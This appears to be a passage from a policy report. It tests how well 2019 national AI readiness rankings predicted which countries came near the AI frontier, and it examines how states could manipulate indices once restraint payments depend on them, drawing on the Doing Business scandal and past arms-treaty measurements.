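*Government Artificial Intelligence Readiness Index 2019* (Miller and Stirling, 2019), produced for Oxford Insights, ranked 194 governments. Singapore came first, followed by the United Kingdom, Germany, the United States and Finland. Sweden and Canada tied for sixth, and France, Denmark and Japan completed the top ten. China was 20th, Israel 21st and South Korea 26th.

Miller and Stirling thought China belonged at or near the top and attributed its low rank at least partly to missing data. They scored each government from 0 to 1 on 11 indicators and added up the scores without estimating missing values. China did not appear in the open government data index they used, so it received no points for that indicator. A perfect score would have raised its total from 7.370 to 8.370, enough only for 11th place. Their own index's focus on public services probably explains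 more of the low rank, since only its indicators for AI startups and private-sector innovation came close to measuring what a frontier developer needs.

Tortoise's first index, published in December 2019, covered 54 countries. Jane Zhang reported in the *South China Morning Post* that the United States scored 100 and China 58.3, followed by the United Kingdom, Canada and Germany. In Zicari (2020), *On The Global AI Index. Interview with Alexandra Mousavizadeh*, the index's director said it measured capacity, meaning the ability to generate and sustain AI solutions "now and in the future". This makes it fairer to test Tortoise's ranking as a forecast than Oxford Insights' ranking. Mousavizadeh named data scientists, researchers published in leading journals and investment in AI companies among the most influential indicators.

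Two explicit predictions accompanied the Tortoise ranking. Mousavizadeh cited experts who expected China to overtake the United States in five to ten years, a period that runs to the end of 2029. Fleming (2020) summarised the findings for the World Economic Forum in *World order is going to be rocked by AI* and wrote that Canada, France, Germany and the United Kingdom would never compete with the two superpowers.

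Stanford HAI did not publish an overall ranking in 2019. Its *AI Index Report* (2019) called such comparisons "notoriously tricky" and offered a tool that let readers set their own parameters. Stanford's scores for 2017 to 2020 come from the 2024 edition, which puts China first for 2017 and the United States first from 2018 onwards. Those scores can't count as forecasts, because the Stanford team chose the indicators and weights after American companies had released the leading models, and one of the indicators was the number of notable models.

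### How far each country is from the frontier

The backtest also needs a measure of which states reached the frontier. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* (2025) found that only seven countries had a model among the world's top 200. Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026) reports Microsoft's estimate of how far each country's best model was behind the frontier, shown here beside the 2019 ranks.

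| Country | Months behind the frontier, October 2025 | Oxford Insights rank, 2019 | Tortoise rank, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| China | 5.3 | 20 | 2 |
| South Korea | 5.9 | 26 | below 5 |
| France | 7.0 | 8 | below 5 |
| United Kingdom | 7.7 | 2 | 3 |
| Canada | 7.8 | 6 | 4 |
| Israel | 11.6 | 21 | below 5 |

Microsoft took its data from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and used seven benchmarks of coding, knowledge and similar skills. The Asia Business Daily's *Exaone 4.0 Just Six Months Behind GPT-5* illustrates the method with China's DeepSeek V3.1. That model came out in September 2025 and performed about as well as OpenAI's o3, which had come out in April, so China was 5.3 months behind.

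The head of LG AI Research, which built the South Korean model, told the newspaper that the result meant a model as good as GPT-5 could emerge in South Korea within six months. That doesn't follow, because the estimate shows how long ago the leader reached the follower's level, and the follower may need more or less time to reach the leader's present level. The estimate is also weak evidence of a country's resources. LG's model had 32 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, which is small for a leading model.

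China has the best evidence for late 2026. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared models that anyone can download with the best proprietary ones available to the public. On 3 December, the leading Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that an American model had reached 93 days earlier. Other estimates of the gap are larger:

| Comparison | Period | Estimated gap |
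|---|---|---|
| Best Chinese open-weight model and best public American model (Raschka) | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Best open-weight and best closed models, any country (Epoch AI) | since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Chinese and American models (Epoch AI) | since 2023 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |

Epoch AI calculated the four-month figure with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score for each model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found a similar lag of about 4.4 months, using data on the length of tasks that models can complete. Neither figure is specific to China. The seven-month average comes from Epoch AI's direct comparison of the two countries and includes years in which China was further behind.

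A single benchmark can make the gap look even smaller. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro, Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points on its main index, according to the software developer Simon Willison. That was three points below Claude Opus 5.5 and two points above three other leading American models, so a Chinese model ranked second on that list.

The gap could also widen. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in late November that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation, which is training a model on a stronger model's answers. A country that has kept up this way depends on access to the leader's models, so its small recent lag may overstate what it could do alone. If the leading states stopped AI development under a treaty, it would have no newer models to train on.

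Converting a difference in scores into months adds uncertainty. Epoch AI's four-month lag corresponds to an average gap of eight points. But a separate Epoch AI analysis found that the best models gained about 14 points a year after reasoning models appeared in September 2024, and at that rate eight points would take almost seven months. The discrepancy suggests that progress was faster in 2026. A contract that specified a lag in months would have to specify how to calculate it.

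It would also have to specify the day, because a lag grows by a day each day until the next release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December. Under the test suggested earlier, which requires a model within three months of the world's best, China would have passed on the first date and failed by two days on the second. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models. Measuring only released models may therefore understate how far a country is behind the real frontier.

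Microsoft's figures for the other five countries are more than a year old. A country that had released nothing better since then would now be more than a year further behind, and Israel met a twelve-month rule by only 0.4 months. The backtest below uses the October 2025 figures for all seven countries to compare them on one scale.

### Hits, false alarms and misses

A hit is a country that was near the top of a 2019 ranking and met the outcome rule. A false alarm ranked near the top but did not meet the rule, and a miss ranked lower but met it. The table shows the number of hits under three outcome rules. For comparison, it includes the ten largest economies of 2019 by gross domestic product (GDP).

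| Outcome rule | Countries that meet it | Oxford Insights top ten | Tortoise top five | GDP top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the world's best model | United States | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Within six months of it | United States, China, South Korea | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Within twelve months of it | The same three, France, United Kingdom, Canada, Israel | 4 | 4 | 5 |

Only the United States meets the strictest rule for having reached the frontier. Epoch AI finds that American developers built every model at the frontier since 2023, and Raschka ranks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first among public models in December 2026. All three lists include the United States, so none misses a country that meets the rule. But the other nine countries in Oxford Insights' top ten are false alarms under this rule, including Singapore, which it ranked first. Tortoise ranked the United States first.

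Under the twelve-month rule, Oxford Insights' hits are the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and France. Its false alarms are Singapore, Germany, Finland, Sweden, Denmark and Japan, and it misses China, South Korea and Israel. Tortoise's top five does better, with the United States, China, the United Kingdom and Canada as hits and Germany as the only false alarm. It misses France, South Korea and Israel, but a list of five had to miss at least two of the seven countries that reached the frontier.

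The predictions that accompanied the Tortoise index have held up so far. Canada, France and the United Kingdom have models within a year of the frontier but have not overtaken either leader. Neither Germany nor Russia, which Tortoise ranked 30th, is among the seven countries. China has not overtaken the United States, though the experts' ten-year forecast has three years left.

Britain's result depends on whether Google DeepMind's models count as British. The table accompanying Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists the company's Gemini 3 Pro under the United Kingdom. Microsoft evidently did not credit Britain with Google's models, since it placed the country 7.7 months behind the frontier and including them would have made that gap much smaller. The models do not count as British under the test of control used for frontier odds, but if they did, both Oxford Insights and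 Tortoise could claim to have identified a second country at or near the frontier.

Being within twelve months of the frontier is also a generous definition of success. The writer Dror Poleg added up the estimated training computation of the notable models in Epoch AI's database and found that the United States and China account for nearly all of it. The other five countries have come within a year of the best benchmark scores with a tiny share of that computation, so they may be good at following the leaders without having the means to join them.

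Model counts give another answer, which varies with the models included. For 2025, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 50 notable models from the United States, 30 from China and five from South Korea. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on AI supply chains, attributes 79 of that year's 164 "frontier models" to Chinese organisations and 68 to American ones. Both use data from Epoch AI, but their different selection criteria reverse the order of the top two countries. A broad criterion can include models far from the frontier. According to Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026), one of Epoch AI's lists starts at 10^23 FLOP, an amount of compute that costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. The compute threshold in Forethought's draft treaty is 10,000 times as high.

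South Korea is the most instructive example of a state that past rankings missed. It is third in both Stanford HAI's count and Microsoft's estimates, but Oxford Insights ranked it 26th and Tortoise placed it outside the top five. If a coalition had used either ranking to set its payments in 2019, it would have offered South Korea less than it offered Germany.

### What the backtest would do to an estimate

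The results can replace the invented percentages in the Bayes' rule example. Under the twelve-month rule, four of the seven successful countries (57%) were in Oxford Insights' top ten, compared with six of the other 187 governments (3.2%). Successful countries were therefore about 18 times as likely as the others to be in the top ten. If experts had put a country's chance at 4% before looking at the ranking, learning that it was in the top ten would raise their estimate to about 43%.

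But most of those 187 governments, such as Tuvalu's and South Sudan's, were never plausible candidates, and the experts would have known that. All seven successes were among the first 30 countries in the ranking. Of the other 23 countries in that group, six (26%) were in the top ten. Using only those 23 as the comparison group lowers the ratio from 18 to about 2.2 and the final probability from 43% to about 8%. If success is worth $100 billion, that lowers the value of the chance from $43 billion to about $8 billion.

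Four of Oxford Insights' ten leading countries came within a year of the frontier, but this 40% hit rate is an imprecise estimate of each country's chance of doing so. Even if the ten were a random sample of similar cases, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from 12% to 74%. They are not a random sample, and some may never have tried to build a leading model. If success means having the world's best model, the rate is one in ten, and the interval runs from 0.3% to 45%.

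### Would GDP have done as well?

Fleming wrote that GDP could not be used to tell which countries were most likely to succeed in AI. The ten largest economies in 2019, by the World Bank's figures, were the United States, China, Japan, Germany, the United Kingdom, India, France, Italy, Brazil and Canada. Five of them were within twelve months of the frontier in 2025, compared with four of Oxford Insights' top ten. The five that were not were Japan, Germany, India, Italy and Brazil. South Korea and Israel were also within twelve months of the frontier but were not among the ten largest economies.

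The extra hit is China, which is only on the GDP list. Among the false alarms, Singapore, Finland, Sweden and Denmark are only in Oxford Insights' top ten, while India, Italy and Brazil are only on the GDP list. Of the eight countries on which the lists disagree, the GDP list was right about five and the Oxford Insights list about three. If coin tosses had decided which list was right about each country, GDP would have done at least this well 36% of the time, so this is not evidence that GDP is the better predictor. But Oxford Insights' 11 indicators of government readiness gave no visible advantage over GDP alone.

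Tortoise has a better claim to have improved on GDP. Four of its top five countries reached the frontier, compared with two or three of the five largest economies. The four largest were the United States, China, Japan and Germany, with the United Kingdom and India almost level in fifth place. Tortoise correctly ranked Canada above Japan, a much larger economy, perhaps because it emphasized researchers and AI specialists. But its whole advantage over GDP comes from one or two countries.

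Computing power would be a more natural single variable. Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography*, which uses Epoch AI's data on 482 computing clusters, gives the United States 77.6% of the world's AI computing performance and China 10.8%. Picking the top two would select the same countries as the six-month rule, except that it would leave out South Korea. But these shares are not useful for a backtest, because companies built much of this capacity after their models had succeeded. Computing power was more evenly distributed before 2020.

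In November 2019, the Top500 list of supercomputers included 228 machines in China and 117 in the United States. A forecaster who used the list would have chosen the right two countries, though probably in the wrong order. A forecaster who used GDP or Tortoise's index would also have chosen both. It was not hard in 2019 to guess that the United States and China would lead, but a negotiator needs help with the states below them.

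### Tests of indices of military power

Scholars of international relations can test composite indices against a much longer record. The best-known index, the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC), averages a state's shares of six world totals: population, urban population, energy consumption, iron and steel production, military personnel and military spending. To compare two states, researchers usually divide one state's CINC score by the sum of both scores. If state A has 6% of the world's capability and state B has 2%, the ratio is 6 ÷ (6 + 2) = 0.75.

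That ratio is a poor guide to A's chance of winning a dispute. In *Prediction, Proxies, and Power* (2019), the political scientists Robert Carroll and Brenton Kenkel tested how well it predicted whether one side won or the dispute ended in stalemate, using international disputes since the nineteenth century that involved threats or uses of force. The ratio predicted these outcomes barely better than guessing.

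Carroll and Kenkel then gave the same six components to machine-learning methods, which could learn from the data how to combine them. The resulting predictions improved on guessing by about ten times as much as the ratio did, so the ratio's formula had discarded most of the useful information in the components. When they repeated 18 published studies that had used the ratio as a control variable, their new measure usually fitted the data better.

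The Composite Index of National Capability (CINC) was the standard measure of national power for decades because it was familiar, even though it was not a good predictor. Negotiators therefore have reason to be cautious about an AI index's final score and to ask for its separate indicators as well. The remedy for CINC was to train a model on past cases, but the AI frontier has too few past cases for that.

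Michael Beckley argued in *The Power of Nations* (2018) that CINC and GDP exaggerate the power of poor, populous countries, because both add up a country's resources without subtracting what it must spend on feeding, policing and protecting its own people. CINC has put China ahead of the United States since the 1990s, when few people would have called China the stronger power. Beckley proposed multiplying GDP by GDP per person as a rough measure of net resources.

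| Country | GDP | Population | GDP per person | GDP × GDP per person, relative to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $2 trillion | 1 billion | $2,000 | 1 |
| B | $1 trillion | 50 million | $20,000 | 5 |

Country A has the larger economy, but a net measure rates country B as five times as powerful. Beckley found that net measures predicted the outcomes of wars and disputes involving great powers over two centuries better than gross measures did. He also re-examined recent studies from leading journals and found that using net measures improved the fit of most of them.

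The same adjustment would not have helped in the AI backtest. Applied to the 2019 figures, it replaces two false alarms in the top ten, India and Brazil, with two others, Australia and Switzerland, so the number of hits under the twelve-month rule stays at five. China falls from second place to fourth, behind Japan and Germany, although it came closest to the United States. A low average income seems to matter less when a government and a few companies can concentrate money and engineers on one project. So an index's success in predicting one kind of contest is weak evidence that it predicts another.

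### Tests of indices of nuclear capability

Nuclear weapons are a closer parallel, because researchers can compare a state's capacity with whether it started a weapons programme and whether it succeeded. Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke did this in *Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2007). A state's score on their capability index rose with each of seven resources it had, such as uranium deposits, chemical engineers and electricity generation. They used yearly data on states since the Second World War and analysed whether a state had a programme separately from whether it had weapons.

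Technological capability and security threats helped explain which states had nuclear weapons programmes. Security threats, economic capability and domestic politics were the important factors in which states possessed the weapons. The technical index was therefore more informative about which states tried to build a bomb than about which succeeded. Hymans's findings on badly managed programmes support the same conclusion. A restraint price, however, depends on a state's chance of success if it tries.

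Like the averages in the AI indices, this index lets one resource make up for the lack of another. Bradley Smith and William Spaniel tried to improve on this in *Introducing ν-CLEAR* (2020) by treating nuclear proficiency as a hidden quantity and inferring it from the nuclear activities each state had carried out. The method comes from educational testing, where a correct answer to a hard question reveals more about a student than a correct answer to an easy one. It also gives each estimate a margin of error, which the AI rankings' headline scores all lack.

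An AI index could use this method. Publishing a national strategy would be an easy item, since dozens of governments have done it, and training a model above 10^26 FLOP would be a hard one. The data would determine how much each achievement counted, and Stanford's 4.4 points for a strategy document would probably shrink. A secretive state with little public data would receive a wide margin of error instead of a misleadingly precise score.

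But proficiency is different from the chance of getting a weapon. Japan and Germany have had advanced nuclear industries for decades and have no nuclear weapons, while Pakistan and North Korea built them with far weaker economies. An analyst who fitted a curve to these four cases alone, without accounting for which states had decided to try, would conclude that industrial strength makes getting a weapon less likely.

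## How states could change their scores once payments depend on them

No government received money for a high score in the 2019 rankings. If a restraint agreement based payments on an index, states could profit from changing their scores, and an index that had predicted reasonably well might stop doing so. Economists call this Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people try to use them for control.

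### Looking closer to the frontier, or further away

A state that is selling its restraint wants to look like a strong candidate. If success is worth $100 billion, the simple pricing rule makes each extra percentage point of probability worth $1 billion. A state that faces export controls, inspections or compulsory contributions wants to look weak, because a high score could mean losing chips, privacy or money. The same government may want to look strong while negotiating the payment and weak afterwards, when inspectors are deciding which countries to watch most closely.

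An agreement could use this conflict by basing benefits and burdens on the same score. If each extra point brought a state $1 billion in payments but $600 million in contributions and inspection costs, the state would gain only $400 million from a false point. A state that cared more about access to chips than about cash might still try to look weak, because its motives to look strong and to look weak would offset each other less.

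It is usually easier for a state to look weak than to look strong. A company can keep a supercomputer off the Top500 list by not submitting a result, and can train a model without releasing it. Neither step reduces what the country can do. To look strong on the same indicators, the country needs a real model and real chips, or convincing fakes.

Fattorini and colleagues replace missing data with the median, so withholding data lowers the score of a country far above the median but raises the score of one below it. A state that wanted the lowest possible score for supercomputers would therefore let one modest machine appear on the list and hide the others.

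### What it costs to move an indicator

What each indicator counts suggests a rough order of cost, from a few officials' time to billions of dollars.

| Indicator or pillar | Index | How to raise it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| National AI strategy | Stanford, Oxford Insights | Publish a document | Very low |
| AI laws and mentions in parliament | Stanford | Pass minor laws, schedule debates | Low |
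| Volume and tone of social media posts | Stanford | Run a publicity campaign or fake accounts | Low |
| AI degree programmes in English | Stanford | Relabel or translate existing courses | Low |
| Governance principles | Oxford Insights | Adopt guidelines | Low |
| Papers, patents and software projects | Stanford | Subsidise quantity | Moderate |
| Private investment | Stanford | Route public money through startups | Moderate to high |
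| AI specialists | Stanford, Oxford Insights | Train or recruit them | High |
| Supercomputers | Stanford, Oxford Insights | Buy and run them | High |
| Models close to the world's best | Neither measures this directly | Train them | Very high |

Cheap changes can have large effects on a state's score and payment. Publishing an AI strategy adds 4.4 points in the 2024 edition of Stanford's index. On the gentler of the two illustrative curves used earlier to price India's restraint, a rise from 17 to 21.4 points increases a state's estimated chance of reaching the frontier from about 7% to 15%, so a state without a strategy could earn about $8 billion by publishing one. If the six Oxford Insights pillars count equally, Switzerland could gain about ten points overall without buying any chips, by matching Egypt's score for policy capacity.

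### False reports, cosmetic changes and real investment

A state makes a false report if it claims chips it does not have. It makes a cosmetic change if the new figure is accurate but its ability to build a frontier model has not changed, as when a university renames a statistics degree. Real investment changes both the figure and the ability. *How Strategic Agents Respond* (2025), a paper on how people react to automated decisions, similarly separates gaming from genuine improvement according to whether a change alters the quality the decision-maker cares about or only the score.

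Designers of scoring systems usually welcome genuine improvement. A bank, for example, is glad when a borrower raises a credit score by becoming more reliable. But a coalition that pays states for restraint does not want them to genuinely improve their AI capacity, because it is paying them not to.

Suppose a state has a 5% chance of reaching the frontier, and success is worth $100 billion. It spends $4 billion on a computing cluster, which doubles its chance to 10%. The coalition's payment for stopping rises from $5 billion to $10 billion, so the state makes a $1 billion profit by building the cluster, and it may also keep the chips. The coalition has paid $5 billion more and now faces a state that is twice as likely to succeed if it breaks the agreement. If the state had lied about having the cluster instead, the coalition would have lost the same $5 billion, but the state's chance would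 still be 5%.

The payment rule also affects which states have a reason to change their scores. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) models people who must pass a threshold and can do nothing, manipulate their data or truly improve. Acting is worthwhile only for people who start above a certain score, and some choose an easier manipulation that may fail over a harder improvement that would certainly succeed. If a coalition paid only states with more than 20 points, a state with 18 would therefore have a strong reason to act, while a state with 5 might have none. Payments that rose gradually with the score would avoid the jump at 20 but give every state some reason to add points.

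### The World Bank's Doing Business index

The best-documented case of a manipulated country index is the World Bank's Doing Business, which ranked about 190 countries by how easy their regulations made it to run a company. It had more influence than any AI ranking has so far. According to an external review for the Bank (Alfaro, Auerbach and colleagues, 2021, *Doing Business*), internal evaluators linked the index to 681 projects with $15.5 billion in lending.

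In 2020, members of the Doing Business team reported irregularities in two editions. The Bank's board then hired the law firm WilmerHale, whose findings appear in Machen, Jones and colleagues (2021), *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020*.

| Country | Edition | What staff changed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2018 | Figures on starting a business, legal rights and taxes | Rose from 85th in the final draft to 78th |
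| Saudi Arabia | 2020 | An extra point for legal rights and a shorter time for tax compliance | Overtook Jordan as the most improved country |
| United Arab Emirates | 2020 | Tax data, because its system resembled Saudi Arabia's | No change in rank |
| Azerbaijan | 2020 | Left out three reforms | Dropped off the list of top improvers |

The Chinese case shows how such a change can happen without anyone inventing data outright. Chinese officials had complained about their country's rank while the Bank was negotiating with its member states for more capital. Machen and colleagues report that aides to the Bank's president asked the team to test adding Hong Kong's data, which would have put China 70th. Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, rejected that for political reasons. The team then considered counting only the better of Beijing and Shanghai, but that rule would also have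 helped other countries. Finally, a few team leaders looked for data points open to "reasonable question". One concerned a Chinese law on which experts disagreed. The three changes they made added less than one point to China's score, which was enough to raise its rank by seven places.

*World Bank Staff Boosted China and Saudi Arabia Rankings*, on niepelt.ch, reports that Georgieva, who later became head of the IMF, said she disagreed "fundamentally with the findings and interpretations" about her role. The investigators wrote that they did not mean to imply improper conduct by Chinese or other government officials. By their account, China did not need to falsify anything, because the Bank had its own reasons to keep an important shareholder happy. AI indices involve similar judgement calls, such as which models are notable and whether Google DeepMind's models count as British. A publisher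 under pressure could therefore favour a country while staying within a defensible reading of its method.

The problem extended beyond a few senior officials. Internal auditors interviewed 15 members of the team for the World Bank's *Data Integrity in the Production Process of the Doing Business Report* (2020). Nine described direct or indirect pressure to manipulate data, and eight of the nine said they had manipulated it. Bank staff also told Alfaro and colleagues that officials in several countries had told the local lawyers and accountants who supplied the data how to answer.

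The Bank had another conflict of interest, because it sold governments advice on improving their scores. Its clients included China and Saudi Arabia. Oxford Insights also advises governments and ranks them, and in the 2025 edition its chief executive mentions supporting many of them in their work on AI. This is not evidence that the scores are biased, but the conflict would be far more serious if a treaty tied billions of dollars to the index.

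The World Bank ended Doing Business on 16 September 2021, the day it published the investigation. It cited the audits and reviews and called trust in its research "vital" (World Bank, 2021). Earlier that month, Alfaro and colleagues had recommended that the Bank keep collecting the data but stop publishing the total score and the ranking, which they thought invited interference. Dropping the ranking would help less in a restraint agreement, because payments would still depend on a number that governments would want to change.

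### How governments respond to rankings

Most governments could improve their Doing Business rank by changing their regulations, without tampering with the index. *The Power of Ranking* (Doshi, Kelley and Simmons, 2019) found that reforms accelerated on average after the World Bank began to publish ranks, and that governments reformed strategically to move up. Some also created committees to improve their rank. In 2006, King Abdullah of Saudi Arabia declared that the country should be in the top ten by 2010.

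The evidence on reforms is observational, so other causes may explain part of the acceleration. There is stronger evidence for one reason governments cared about their rank. In a separate experiment, Doshi and colleagues varied the information they showed professional investors and found that a country's rank affected how the investors judged opportunities there.

India's record in the World Bank's Doing Business ranking shows how hard it is to tell how much of a rise comes from reform and how much from changes to the index. India rose from 142nd place in 2014 to 63rd in 2019, according to the Centre for Financial Accountability's *Ease of Doing Business*. Part of the rise followed real administrative change. Brookings' *How one country responded to disappointing Doing Business scores* reports that the number of procedures for a construction permit fell from 33 to 18 and the waiting time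 from 191 days to 95, and that India's rank on that indicator improved from 183rd to 52nd. But the Center for Global Development's *Change World Bank Methodology Not Reform Explains India's Rise Doing Business* attributes much of the movement in India's overall rank to changes in how the Bank built the index, especially the addition of new countries. Stanford's revisions make changes in AI rankings hard to interpret for the same reason.

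Governments already set targets for AI rankings. Turkey's national AI strategy for 2021–2025 aimed for a place among the top 20 countries in international AI indices, and Uzbekistan's strategy for 2030 aims for the top 50 in the Oxford Insights index. Iida and colleagues say that national governments use their index as a key benchmark, and that they broadened its central question partly to give governments more useful recommendations. Governments therefore know which indicators to work on, and have started before any money depends on their scores.

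### Why the best rule responds less to data that states can change

Subtracting the average inflation from every score would correct a negotiator's estimates only if all states inflated their scores equally. If some states are better at it than others, a high score could come from a strong state or from a weak one that is good at inflating its figures.

Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, study this problem with a model in which people inflate their data more when the decision depends more strongly on it. Their main numerical example can be translated into four states. Two have a true strength of 40 and two of 60. In each pair, one state never pads its score, while the other adds 20 points if the negotiator gives the score full weight, and proportionally less at lower weights. The negotiator estimates each state's strength as

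estimate = 50 + weight × (reported score − average reported score)

| State | True strength | Padding at full weight | Estimate with weight 1 | Estimate with weight 0.59 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 0 | 30 | 40.6 |
| B | 40 | 20 | 50 | 47.6 |
| C | 60 | 0 | 50 | 52.4 |
| D | 60 | 20 | 70 | 59.4 |

A weight of 1 would give exact estimates if no state padded its score. With padding, every estimate is off by 10 points, and B looks as strong as C. The negotiator would do no worse by ignoring the scores and assuming all four states have a strength of 50. With a weight of 0.59, B and D add only 11.8 points each. The estimates for A and D are then within a point of the truth, and the estimates for B and C are off by 7.6 points. The average squared error falls from 100 to 29.

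The weight of 0.59 balances two errors. For a weight w, the average squared error in this example is

100 × ((1 − w)² + w⁴)

The first term grows when the negotiator responds too little to real differences, and the second grows when states pad their scores more. If padding were twice as easy, or the reward for it twice as large, the second term would be four times as big and the best weight would fall to about 0.42. An indicator with a suitably high weight in a public ranking may therefore need a much lower weight in a formula that pays out billions.

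Negotiators would find it hard to stick to the lower weight of 0.59. Once states have submitted their scores under that weight, a weight of 0.74 would fit the data better. But if states expect the coalition to switch, they will pad their scores more. A negotiator who kept re-estimating the weight from new data would settle at 0.68, where the average squared error is about 32, compared with 29 at 0.59. The parties would have to fix the lower weight in advance and keep it even when a higher one would fit the data better.

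*Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2019) extends the analysis to several indicators at once. The most accurate score gives some indicators less weight than a naive prediction would, to discourage padding, and gives others more so that the total is right on average. An indicator's weight needs a larger reduction if those being scored differ more in their ability to manipulate it. Social media activity is a good candidate for a large reduction, since only some governments can organise thousands of accounts.

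Ball also finds that an intermediary can improve decisions by releasing only the total score, because a decision-maker who cannot see the separate indicators cannot reweight them later. This would be difficult in a treaty because states would want to check their scores. Machen and colleagues recommended that the World Bank consider opening its underlying data to outside researchers as a safeguard against tampering. Secrecy would help the coalition keep its promise but make it harder to catch a publisher that altered the data.

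Lower weights also bring the payments closer together. In the example, C has a strength of 60 but receives credit for only 52.4. A strong state that reports honestly might therefore reject the offer, and the coalition would lose the state whose restraint it most wanted. Both models also treat all manipulation as padding and leave out real investment made to raise the payment. Such investment would give the coalition another reason to respond weakly to new activity.

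### Remedies and their costs

Keeping only indicators that are hard to fake, such as computing capacity and the performance of a country's best model, would remove the reward for strategies and social media campaigns. But states that would otherwise have padded their scores harmlessly might build computing clusters instead, and so gain the capacity that the coalition fears. The change would also do little about states that want to look weak, since they can hide chips and models more easily than they can invent them. And a formula with two or three indicators would miss other things that affect a state's chances, such as the experience of its researchers.

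Audits can catch false reports, but a cosmetic change would pass because the data are true. AI indices have far fewer data points to check than Doing Business, which required about 490,000 a year and a team of about 60 staff and consultants. Stanford's 2024 edition has about 1,500 combinations of country and indicator, and the latest Oxford Insights edition has about 13,500. But each check could be more intrusive. Anyone can read a national strategy, but verifying a private cluster requires access to a company's buildings and records, which a government may refuse for security reasons.

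Auditors must check the publisher as well as the states. After circulating drafts of three Doing Business editions within the World Bank, the team made 112 changes to the data. The Bank's auditors found no documented approval from management above the team for any of them. Nine of the changes, which were the irregularities that staff later reported, also lacked an adequate written reason. Alfaro and colleagues proposed a permanent outside board that would reproduce the full results before each publication. A restraint agreement could require the same, but this would slow updates and cause arguments over who sits on the board.

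A past cut-off date is the only one of these remedies that also removes the reward for new investment. The parties would base payments on data from before the negotiations, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty used a date in 1967 to define the nuclear-weapon states. If a deal signed in 2027 used figures for 2024, a state that built a computing cluster in 2026 would not receive a higher payment for it. The parties would have to keep a copy of the dataset, because publishers revise their past rankings.

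The drawback of a cut-off date is that old data can be badly wrong, as the 2019 rankings were about South Korea. A state that had made real progress since the cut-off would ask for a larger payment or reject the deal. Although a cut-off prevents new concealment, a secretive state's old score would still be too low because it would omit what the state had already hidden.

The parties could compromise by counting the old score for 80% and the current one for 20%, so that five points of padding in the current score would raise the total by only one. Work by Alessandro Bonatti and Gonzalo Cisternas, which Frankel and Kartik cite, offers some theoretical support for this. It studies companies that set prices using customers' past purchases. The companies learn more about their customers from a score that gives recent behaviour less weight, because customers then have less reason to change what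 they buy. However, AI capacity changes faster than most buying habits, so old data on states become outdated sooner.

A data cut-off also works best the first time. If governments expect another agreement in 2032 to use data from 2030, they have a reason to build AI capacity by 2030. Even the first agreement may not surprise them, because proposals to pay states for restraint are already public. A coalition could promise never to update the payments, but payments in 2035 would then still be based on data from 2024.

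## What international agreements have used to measure states

States have accepted many measurements for dividing obligations or money among themselves, including the 1967 cut-off in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Each time, negotiators had to choose what to measure, who would supply the figures and whether to update them. Their choices show what kinds of measurement governments will tolerate when obligations or money depend on the result.

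### Warships by the ton

Five naval powers signed the Washington Naval Treaty in February 1922 to end an expensive race in battleships. They compared fleets by the total tonnage of their capital ships, meaning warships, other than aircraft carriers, that displaced more than 10,000 tons or carried guns with a calibre above eight inches. The United States and the British Empire could each have 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000 (60% of the American limit), and France and Italy 175,000 each.

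Even tonnage needed a definition, because a ship's weight depends on what is on board. The negotiators settled on "standard displacement", the weight of a ship ready for sea with its crew and ammunition but without fuel. They disagreed about how to count unfinished ships. American officials counted them in proportion to the work done, which put Japan near 60% of the American total. Japanese naval experts wanted to count only finished ships and asked for 70%.

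The hardest case was the *Mutsu*, a battleship that Japan considered finished and the Americans wanted scrapped. Under the compromise described by Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history blog, Japan kept the *Mutsu* and scrapped more of its older ships, the United States completed two more battleships, and Britain could build two new ones. France at first demanded 350,000 tons, twice what it eventually accepted. According to *Washington Naval Treaty*, an encyclopedia article, concessions on cruisers and submarines helped persuade it to accept less.

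The ratios also partly reflected what each country could have built. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* explains that Katō Tomosaburō, who led the Japanese delegation, saw that limits could favour Japan because the Americans would have to reduce their fleet too. In an unlimited race, the country with more steel and shipyards would probably have pulled further ahead. But the treaty measured only ships, not steel or shipyards.

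The governments supplied the figures themselves. Each had to tell the others when it laid down a replacement ship and how large the ship would be. The treaty's main weakness was that it capped the size of a cruiser but not the number of cruisers, so the powers competed in building cruisers instead, until Britain, the United States and Japan agreed on limits in 1930. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, which expired at the end of 1936.

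### The League of Nations and war potential

The League of Nations first tried to extend the naval approach to armies. In 1922 Lord Esher, a British member of one of its commissions, proposed limiting peacetime forces in units of 30,000 men, with six for France, four for Italy and three for Britain. Critics found the numbers arbitrary, and the League dropped the plan.

The League of Nations' second attempt was closer to a composite index. In 1925 its Council asked a Preparatory Commission to consider how to set a scale of permitted armaments that took account of each country's population, resources, geography, railways and vulnerable frontiers, among other things. France strongly supported counting this "war potential". Germany had more people and more heavy industry than France, but the Treaty of Versailles limited it to a small army, so a comparison of existing forces would have made it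 look harmless.

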